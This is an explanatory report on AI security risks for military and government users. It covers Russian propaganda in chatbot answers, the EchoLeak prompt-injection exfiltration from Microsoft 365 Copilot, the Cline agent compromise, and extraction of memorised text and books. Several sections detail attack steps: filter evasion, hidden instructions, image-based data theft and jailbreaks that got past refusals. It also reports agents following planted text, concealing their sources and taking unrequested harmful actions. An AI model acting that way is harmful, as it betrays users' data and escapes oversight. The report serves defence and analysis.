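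On average, 8% of answers linked to Pravda, but the share differed sharply between questions. The researchers asked each question 32 times across four chatbots and two cities. Three questions concerned famous claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of those 96 answers linked to Pravda. Five questions came from the NewsGuard audit, and 14 of their 160 answers (9%) linked to Pravda. The last five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of their 160 answers (12.5%) did so. The results varied even more by chatbot. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, equal to 35% of its answers to the ten narrower questions, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

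The two audits found fairly similar shares of answers linking to Pravda. Riddle, a journal on Russian affairs, reports that 56 of the 450 answers in the NewsGuard audit did so, or 12%. The audits differ mainly in how many answers endorsed the false story, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of that difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and demanded a yes or no with sources. They accuse NewsGuard of using prompts designed to evade safety filters and of not publishing the full set. They also complain that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That objection looks weak against the 33.5% figure, since NewsGuard's breakdown counts debunking answers separately.

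Neither audit can trace most of the false answers to the network. About 150 answers in the NewsGuard audit repeated a false story, and at least 95 of those did not link to a Pravda site. In the later study, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim had no such link. The models may have retrieved Pravda pages without citing them, or they may have taken the claims from other websites or from their training data.

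Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. They reason that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. This is a fair argument about the operators' intentions, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because planted pages rank highly in data voids and a network that copies everything will fill some of them by accident.

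Audit results for newer models also depend on the questions asked. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, using a neutral and a leading question for each (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. GDI chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage, and both models it tested repeated the claim in about 70% of answers.

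| Audit | Choice of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda; ten chatbots | 33.5% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, from famous to obscure claims; four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories that NewsGuard had fact-checked; six chatbots | About 75% debunked the story |
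| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage; two models | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim with a clear warning, so it is not comparable with NewsGuard's 33.5%. The shares of answers that presented the claim as true, calculated from GDI's figures, are the better comparison. By this measure, 2026 models still seem to have a serious problem in data voids but to handle well-covered falsehoods much better. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, which is probably true of use by the public.

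### What an intelligence analyst asks

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available material, such as news, social media and satellite images. Analysts routinely ask whether a village has fallen, which unit is in a town or what a strike hit. The audited chatbots did worst on narrow, recent questions like these, so the rates for obscure questions indicate the military risk better than any average.

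The audits tested consumer products, and neither of GDI's two models is on GenAI.mil. But Gemini's answers on GenAI.mil do draw on web search, so an officer who asks it about a minor front-line claim could encounter the same void. NPR also found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the false stories they covered, so an analyst who reads them instead of asking a chatbot may be no safer.

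A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. *Weaponised Algorithms*, an audit by the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome, tested six models on seven well-known Russian claims in three languages, according to Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне*. ChatGPT and Claude were mostly accurate. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 supported none of the claims in English or Ukrainian, but supported two of the seven (29%) in Russian. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for analysts to test a model in the languages they work in.

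A closed collection of vetted documents is much safer from outsiders, who cannot publish into it. An insider with upload permission could still plant false content, and *PoisonedRAG* suggests that a large archive does not protect against a few well-targeted files. False content can also enter less noticeably when an analyst saves a web article, or a chatbot's summary of one, into the unit's files. If the note about its origin gets lost, the next search will return the claim as an internal document.

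### Blocklists, allowlists and labels

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), notes that a developer can block a site from retrieval when a question is asked, but cannot easily remove text a model has already learned. DFRLab found that the number of English-language Pravda articles in the Common Crawl web archive rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. It could not show that any model had learned them, because the open model it tested predates most of them. That model also failed to reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The 40,000 Pravda articles are ordinary propaganda, so they are not equivalent to the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, which all taught the same response to one trigger.

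Blocklists go out of date quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) warns that the network continually adds domains, so new ones could appear the day after a developer blocked all the old ones. Even a current list may achieve little. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The listed sites appeared in 30 answers without the list and one with it, but about as many answers agreed with the claim (10 against 13). The sample is small, but one likely explanation is that unlisted sites had repeated the same claims.

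NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports a much better result, in which the company's data "completely eliminated" false claims from a model's answers. However, NewsGuard was testing its own product on known Russian claims, and a story that nobody has catalogued yet would be a harder test.

An allowlist admits only approved sources, which keeps out newly registered domains, but approved sites can import the same material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda domains among Wikipedia's source links. An allowlist also loses coverage where analysts most need it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only existing debunking of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish. A list of large English-language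 outlets would have excluded it. This loss hardly matters to a clerk looking up regulations, for whom an allowlist is the sensible default. An analyst following a war, however, needs local newspapers, Telegram channels and the enemy's own statements, because even a false claim of victory is useful intelligence.

For that analyst, labelling sources is more useful than excluding them. Claude's answer about Volnoye attributed the claim of its capture to Russia's defence ministry, noted that every report it found came from Russian state media, and said it had found no independent confirmation, which is roughly what a competent human would write. But models don't label sources consistently. Of the 30 answers in Alyukov's study that linked to Pravda without supporting its claims, a third presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source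 of disinformation. In NPR's test, Meta AI's first warning about one false story came in the sixth paragraph. Retrieval software should therefore attach the label itself, from a list that people maintain, and display it beside the claim.

When cross-checking a claim, analysts or software have to trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Ten Pravda sites with the same article are one source, but software that counts agreeing pages will treat the copies as confirmation. In a data void there may be only one origin, and the correct answer is then that no independent source has confirmed the claim. Asking the same question several times is an easy extra check. Over eight attempts on Volnoye, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact, and an analyst who saw only one answer would not have known how much they varied.

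## Prompt injection through email: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The false Pravda pages can mislead a model, but an email containing instructions can do more damage, because a model that follows them may disclose its user's files. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. An outsider could put instructions in an email to an employee, and Copilot would later follow them and send internal data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything.

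Copilot resembles the assistant most headquarters would like to have. When an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and passes the relevant passages to a model. Only employees can ask it questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account and no inside help, but can email the employee and expect them to use Copilot occasionally.

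### Arrival, retrieval, obedience, exit

The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reach the model. The researchers managed this by wording the email as a request to its human reader, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that good training data for such classifiers is scarce, and that an injection can take any topic, tone or language. Office emails also often ask people to find and compile information, so a classifier strict enough to catch this email would probably block many legitimate ones.

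The email then had no effect until Copilot retrieved it. Retrieval software commonly converts each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the passages closest to the user's question. A short email about one subject would be retrieved only when someone asked about that subject. Ravia's team therefore wrote a long email that the software would split into pieces. Each piece looked like a guide to a different routine office matter and contained the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

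The principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, should have protected Copilot here. A stranger's email does not need to be in the same prompt as internal files, but Copilot put them together by default. Aim Security's accounts conflict on whether customers could have changed this default. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, whereas the company's *EchoLeak* page states that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added the setting when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches added such options.

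Once the email was in the prompt, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context (the chat history, the files it had just fetched, and details such as the user's name). Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because text from an untrusted source led the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot enforced no rule against this. The attacker could reach only what the employee's question had brought up, not the whole archive, but did not need to know what the files contained, because the model searched them and chose what to extract.

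Getting the data out took the most work, because Copilot could not send email. The researchers had the model write a web link to their server with the stolen text inside the address. Copilot's software deleted external links from answers, but it missed a less common format that puts the address on a separate line. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically.

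The browser blocked the image because Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains. But these included a Microsoft Teams address with a preview service that fetches any page on request. The researchers routed the image through that service, so Microsoft's server sent the data to theirs. They had also found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

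Copilot normally names the sources it used, and seeing the email among them might have made an employee suspicious. The email contained an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list it as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection leading to actual data theft from an AI system in everyday use. Willison (2025), however, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the technique as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in needing no click and in exposing such a wide range of data.

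### Severity, repair and exploitation

EchoLeak's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. According to GCVE (2025), a database that republishes these records, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack was easy, required no privileges and seriously compromised confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because the company counted the damage as spreading beyond Copilot to other systems.

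Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Customers did not have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because customers mostly have to rely on Microsoft's statement and the attack was designed to leave the victim nothing to notice.

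The repair dealt mainly with how data left the system. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the overlooked type of link and embedded images from incoming external content. Engineers can correct the flaws in the link filter and the preview service because they were ordinary software errors, but they had no comparable correction for a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

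Similar flaws have kept appearing. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) records that Capsule Security found a way to use public web forms to extract corporate data from two agent platforms, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both vendors issued patches. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, and Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

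### Why the flaw is structural

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own and read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries are a complete remedy for SQL injection. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value, even if it contains a command.

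In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that a language model cannot have a boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token from everything in its prompt, whoever wrote it. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and nothing inside the model marks that text as data.

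Developers can train a model to prioritise its proper instructions, or put labels around outside text. Reddy and Gujral recommend labels as part of a "hard separation" that could have blocked EchoLeak. David C accepts that labels make an attack harder, but he regards all such methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. His position is more convincing because a database cannot run a parameter as a command, whereas a label works only if the model follows it. Hostile text in the same prompt can cause the model to ignore the label.

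He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges gets to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in a conventional program, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit the damage. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be unsuitable.

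This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. David C writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, which leaves open the possibility that a different kind of model might. OpenAI broadly agrees with him, against its own commercial interest. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that operates a web browser, concedes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI expects to reduce the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do. It trained a model to invent injections, test them on a simulated copy of the agent and improve them after each failure, then trained the agent to resist the ones that worked.

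The Decoder objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a fraud but only the developer can repair the model. The objection is fair, and it applies even more to armed forces, which can order their staff to take training but cannot retrain a vendor's model. The Decoder also finds it hard to justify using agents on confidential documents while the flaw remains. That is too strict as a general rule, because the danger depends a good deal on what else the agent can access.

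### Three conditions for theft

Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". In EchoLeak, these were the employee's files, the stranger's email and the image request. If any one is missing, the theft fails, even if the model still follows the injected instruction.

A staff officer's assistant might, unlike GenAI.mil's agents in the spring of 2026, read unclassified email and search the unit's shared files, which include convoy schedules, personnel lists and readiness reports. Contractors, local officials and members of the public all email the officer. A foreign intelligence service could send a long email that mentions fuel, leave and road movements. When the officer later asked about tomorrow's convoy, the assistant would retrieve that email along with the schedule. If the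 assistant displays remote images or can send mail, the attacker would also have a way to get the data out.

Removing the assistant's access to private data would make it fairly useless. Excluding external email is more practical and would have stopped EchoLeak, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has taken over a colleague's or ally's account. Blocking the routes by which data can leave is the most promising option, because it relies on ordinary network controls that work even when an injected prompt has manipulated the model. Those controls have to cover every service that can forward a request, since EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's list of approved domains through a single Teams address.

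Asking the officer to approve each outgoing message, as OpenAI's browser agent does before sending an email, would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the officer would have asked Copilot a question and received an answer, with no message to approve.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the assistant could summarise a contractor's email but could not open the shared drive during the same task. The officer would lose some convenience, since the assistant could no longer check the contractor's question against the unit's records. Some designs enforce similar restrictions in conventional software around the model, including one that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

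### The same assistant on a classified network

A secret network with no internet connection cannot send data to a foreign server, but staff can still bring in open-source reports, allied documents and contractors' manuals that contain planted instructions.

Such an instruction can corrupt the assistant's advice. For example, it could make the assistant describe a mined road as clear or rank one course of action above another. EchoLeak's method of hiding its source would work equally well here, so the officer might not learn which document had influenced the answer. The attacker gets no confirmation that the attack worked, but sabotage does not require it.

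If the assistant has tools, a malicious email can also make it take harmful actions. OpenAI's automated attacker produced an email that a browser agent read while handling its user's request for an out-of-office reply. The agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. No secret left the company. A similar attack on a military assistant could cancel a delivery or send an order to the wrong unit, entirely inside a closed network.

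Systems can also be less isolated than they appear on a network diagram. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT runs code in containers that have no direct internet access and cannot contact one another. But all of them could reach the same internal store of software packages and attach notes to its entries. The researchers used one account to leave instructions in those notes. A victim's agent, prompted to look there, followed the instructions and wrote data from the victim's Gmail back into the store for the attacker to collect.

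OpenAI has closed that path, which also required the attacker to get a prompt or a shared conversation to the victim. On a classified network, the attacker would also need an account, which probably means an insider or a compromised user. But secret networks keep some material from most of their users, and such a shared store could carry it from a restricted compartment to someone without access. Testers should therefore look for routes between compartments as well as to the internet.

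### What changes when a model can act

The best-documented case of 2026 involves Cline, an open-source programming assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and answer problem reports filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The software copied the report's title straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

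Security researcher Adnan Khan describes in *Clinejection* (2026) how a title worded like an error message led the agent to install software the attacker chose. The attack worked every time he tried it on his own copy of the project.

The agent had direct access to little worth stealing, but Cline's automated jobs shared a cache, which stores files so they don't have to be downloaded again. The attacker's software could replace the genuine files in the cache with altered ones. The job that published Cline's nightly test version used those files and held publishing credentials that could also release the regular version to every user.

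Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. The company removed the agent only when he published his findings on 9 February. It then told him it had replaced all its publishing credentials, but had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline replaced the release after eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

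Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code and that its extensions for code editors were never affected. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a forensic account, dates the theft of the credentials to 27 January and finds the evidence consistent with a research demonstration, so the intruder may well have meant no harm. It also treats the prompt injection as the way in, whereas Khan, when he published, called the agent the most obvious path but admitted that he could not be sure.

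The researchers who found EchoLeak had to defeat several safeguards, largely because Copilot could only write text, which they had to turn into a network request. Cline's agent could run commands, so one sentence was enough to start a conventional break-in. A military agent with few permissions of its own could be just as dangerous if it shares storage with a more privileged system, such as one that distributes software to other units.

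Agents can also act too quickly for a warning to help. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that users can connect to Gmail. Manus detected a plainly worded injection and warned its owner. When the researchers disguised harmless code in an obscure notation, Manus decoded and ran it before issuing a warning. The developers have since fixed this flaw. After a late warning, the officer can still discard a bad summary, but another unit may already have acted on an order.

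Agents leave more traces than chatbots. David C recommends logging their tool calls and investigating the failures, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work. Cline's records support this advice. Its nightly publishing jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, two weeks before the unauthorised release, and it was Khan, an outsider, who noticed.

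## Sensitive-data leakage: memorised text, user uploads and combined records

EchoLeak needed a hostile email, but a language-model system can also leak information without a planted instruction. The model may reproduce text it memorised in training, a user may upload a file to a chatbot not approved for it, or the system may answer an authorised question by combining harmless records that together reveal a secret.

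### Text recovered from trained models

A model memorises a passage when training makes each token very likely to follow the ones before it, not by storing the document as a file. If a model gives the right next token a 90% chance throughout a 50-token passage, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50, or 0.5%). At 99% per token, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts.

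Repeated text is easier to recover because each copy makes the model more likely to reproduce it, whereas later training partly overwrites the effect of a passage that occurs once. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They first tested nine open models whose training data anyone can search. They prompted each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. They chose 50 because news articles written after the data was collected shared no run longer than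 25 tokens with it, apart from quotations. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised text.

ChatGPT seemed far safer under the same test, because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation instead of continuing a text. But when the researchers got it to repeat a single word endlessly, it eventually stopped behaving like an assistant and produced text from the web. It then emitted training data 150 times as often as in normal use. The team compared the output with nine terabytes of public web data and confirmed more than 10,000 memorised examples, at a cost of about $200. The attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT, but it showed that training a model to act as an assistant can hide memorised text without removing it. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

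A short test can badly underestimate how much a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues estimated from the first billion tokens of one open model's output that it would yield at least 3.6 million different memorised strings. When they generated 500 times as much output, they found over 30 million.

Removing duplicate documents before training made no clear difference in this study to how much memorised text the models produced. The larger Pythia model trained on deduplicated text produced memorised strings slightly more often than its counterpart trained on the original text (0.60% of output against 0.55%). One likely reason is that Pythia's developers trained both for the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated model's training repeated each remaining document more often.

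### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that submits randomly garbled versions of the request until the model complies. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The researchers then repeatedly asked each model to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

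To exclude coincidental matches, the researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words in the right order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
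| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 |

These results come from single runs with settings chosen separately for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by safety. The book is also an extreme case. The team tried 13 books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less, although Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books. Popular books exist in many copies and quotations online. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for *The Duchess War*, a much less famous romance novel, and for a novel published after their training data ended. The failure with the later novel is good evidence that the models were remembering the other books and not guessing.

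The safeguards delayed the extraction more than they prevented it. Gemini's interface sometimes stopped returning text and cited a rule against reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers got round this by changing the settings and rewording the request. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for shorter passages. GPT-4.1 resisted best, refusing at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes granted the same request later. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the procedure in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, it still worked on some systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and they may leak either more or less text.

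### Training on classified data

Ahmed and colleagues count only near-verbatim passages of 100 words, which is too strict a measure for a military model because an informant's name may be just two words long. By this measure, they recovered nothing from *A Game of Thrones* with GPT-4.1, yet the model's output still followed parts of the plot and used the characters' names. They did not measure this kind of overlap systematically. If a model paraphrased an intelligence report and kept the names, that would be a serious leak.

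The Pentagon is considering training of this kind. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, drawing on a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would produce separate military versions, so the classified data would not enter the public ChatGPT or Grok.

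This protects against outsiders but not against colleagues. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, warned that such a model could reveal an agent's name to military personnel without the necessary clearance, according to the Greek news site MyPortal. Repetition increases the risk, and because intelligence summaries quote earlier summaries, a sentence about one source may recur in dozens of documents. Military reports also follow fixed formats, so an insider could easily guess how one begins and ask the model to continue.

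No public report by early October 2026 showed that the training had begun. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describe the agreements of May 2026, which concern deployment on classified networks. A deployed model can read a secret document to answer a question without keeping any of it in its weights. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) calls the new models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which could equally mean tuning on unclassified manuals.

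The facilities are coming, however. A presidential directive of June 2026 calls for a roadmap towards AI computing centres with high-security requirements, ExecutiveGov reports. In July the defence contractor Leidos and the cloud company CoreWeave offered classified computing for training and fine-tuning, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*. The announcement of this product doesn't mean that the Pentagon has used it to train anything.

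The department intends to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models perform. This trial would not measure leakage as planned. Testers could measure it too by adding invented secrets to the trial data, some once and some many times, and then trying to extract them.

Storing knowledge in a model's weights also makes it harder to replace the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors', and that the department wants several models because the leading model changes every month. A new model can use an existing document library immediately. The department would have to repeat any training on secret data for each replacement, and would then have another set of sensitive weights to guard.

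### Files uploaded to public chatbots

The most prominent known upload case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian networks. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", according to Public TV. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off automated alerts designed to prevent leaks of government material, and that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, reviewed whether any had been exposed.

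Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most employees. He had asked for an exception soon after he joined in May 2025. CISA described his use as short-term and limited, and told reporters that he had last used the tool in mid-July, but officials had dated the alerts to August. CISA's statement about its own director can't disprove the officials' account, although IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats it as if it did.

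On 5 February Senator Charles Grassley asked for the list of documents, the findings of the review and details of any attempt to have OpenAI remove the files. He set a deadline of 19 February (Grassley, 2026), but the answers are still not public, so nobody outside government can judge how much harm the uploads did.

After an upload, the main danger is the stored copy. Fortune (2026) notes that a commercial provider may later train on such documents or keep them in a temporary cache that its staff can see. For the reasons already given, a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word a contract that appears only once in its training data, but a stored file is complete, and a hacker or a court can obtain it. Deleting the conversation may not help. From May to September 2025, a US court order in the New York Times's copyright case required OpenAI to keep consumer chats that users had deleted.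 Gottumukkala's uploads would have fallen within that period.

Evidence of unauthorised use in the armed forces is thinner and mostly indirect. In September 2023 the US Space Force told its members to stop using web-based generative AI tools without approval, partly because of the risk of data aggregation, which suggests that some were already using them. At a defence conference three years later, an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes on a personal Claude subscription at home. The official didn't admit to using government files on the personal account, and the times are one person's estimate. Another official at the same event refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI at least once, and staff under such orders will be tempted to use the better tool at home.

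GenAI.mil is the department's main answer, since people are less likely to break a rule when they have a decent approved product. Part of the gap between it and commercial products may be that some staff don't know what it can do. The official with the Claude subscription complained that GenAI.mil users could not build agents, although colleagues had been doing so since the spring. The platform still could not work inside the official's inbox, and some staff will prefer commercial products as long as they do more.

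Blocking unapproved websites prevents only some leaks, because an update can add a chatbot to approved software. MeriTalk reports a case from Brandon Dixon, whose company sells security software for computers and phones. After WhatsApp added Meta's AI assistant, human-resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through the app, which their employer had approved. Organisations therefore have to check what approved programs do with data after each update.

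### Secrets assembled from permitted records

The third kind of leak can happen even when everyone follows the rules, as in Garrett Lee's hypothetical readiness forecast. Suppose one record shows that eight of a transport company's 20 trucks need new gearboxes. A supply record puts delivery ten weeks away, and a schedule has the company deploying in six. A model that matches the unit names and part numbers can conclude that the company will deploy with 12 working trucks. A mechanic, a supply clerk and a planner each need one of those facts, but the conclusion would be valuable to an enemy.

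Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship whose disclosure could damage national security and which the individual items do not reveal. The truck forecast could meet both conditions.

In a familiar military example, combined records revealed sensitive information without a language model. The fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes in 2017. One soldier's run reveals little, but in January 2018 a student noticed that the combined routes traced the outlines of bases in Syria and Afghanistan. The Pentagon later banned location-tracking features on devices in operational areas, which stopped the data from being collected there.

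A model removes most of the effort of combining records, and that effort used to protect the result. Anyone who can read all three truck records could work out the answer for one company by hand, but doing it for every unit in a division used to take a staff section days. The old rule also depends on someone deliberately assembling a document and considering how to mark it. A chatbot makes a new compilation whenever someone asks a question, and the officer who receives it may paste it straight into an unclassified email.

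Lee argues that organisations must protect "insights we don't even know our data could reveal". This advice is hard to follow because officials cannot write rules for conclusions they have not foreseen. They can at least list combinations they know to be dangerous, such as spare-parts shortages with deployment dates, and have the software raise the classification marking of any answer that draws on both. Raising the marking of every answer that draws on several sources would miss fewer dangerous combinations but would add to the overclassification that the Air Force already complains about.

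### Access checks, separate models and output filters

Access checks before retrieval are the most dependable protection for stored documents. The software looks up which files the user may read, searches only those and passes no others to the model. The check comes first because a model that has already received a forbidden file can only be instructed not to reveal it, and clever questioning may defeat that instruction. Chen and colleagues cite attacks in which users extract private content from a retrieval store through their queries, and others that recover sensitive information from the numerical index used for searching. The index therefore needs the same protection as the files.

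These checks work only as well as the permissions they rely on, and they can't stop leaks of memorised text, which is stored in the model's weights and has no access list. Fortune describes government systems that keep sensitive material in walled-off libraries and use the commercial model only to process it. The model won't memorise this material as long as nobody trains it on the library.

If the Pentagon does train models on classified data, it can keep a separate model for each classification level and let people query only models trained on data they may see. A model trained on top-secret reports would then stay on the top-secret network. But people with the same clearance may have access to different compartments, and ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations. Nobody will train that many models, whereas retrieval software can handle each combination with a simple permission check.

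Output filters inspect an answer before the user sees it. They can block exact copies of known text and obvious markers such as a classification heading. The book experiments suggest that a determined user can often avoid them by asking for less at a time. A filter that looks for copied sentences will also miss a paraphrase, and it cannot catch the truck forecast because no existing document contains a matching sentence.

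### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits memorisation during training and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one record. A randomised training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

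Here Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and *ε* limits how much a single record can change the result. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. The term *δ* is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

With *ε* = 2, e^*ε* is about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain report would name an informant by chance in one in a million answers, including the report can raise that rate to at most 7.4 in a million, plus *δ*. The guarantee applies to the trained weights, so it holds no matter how someone questions the model.

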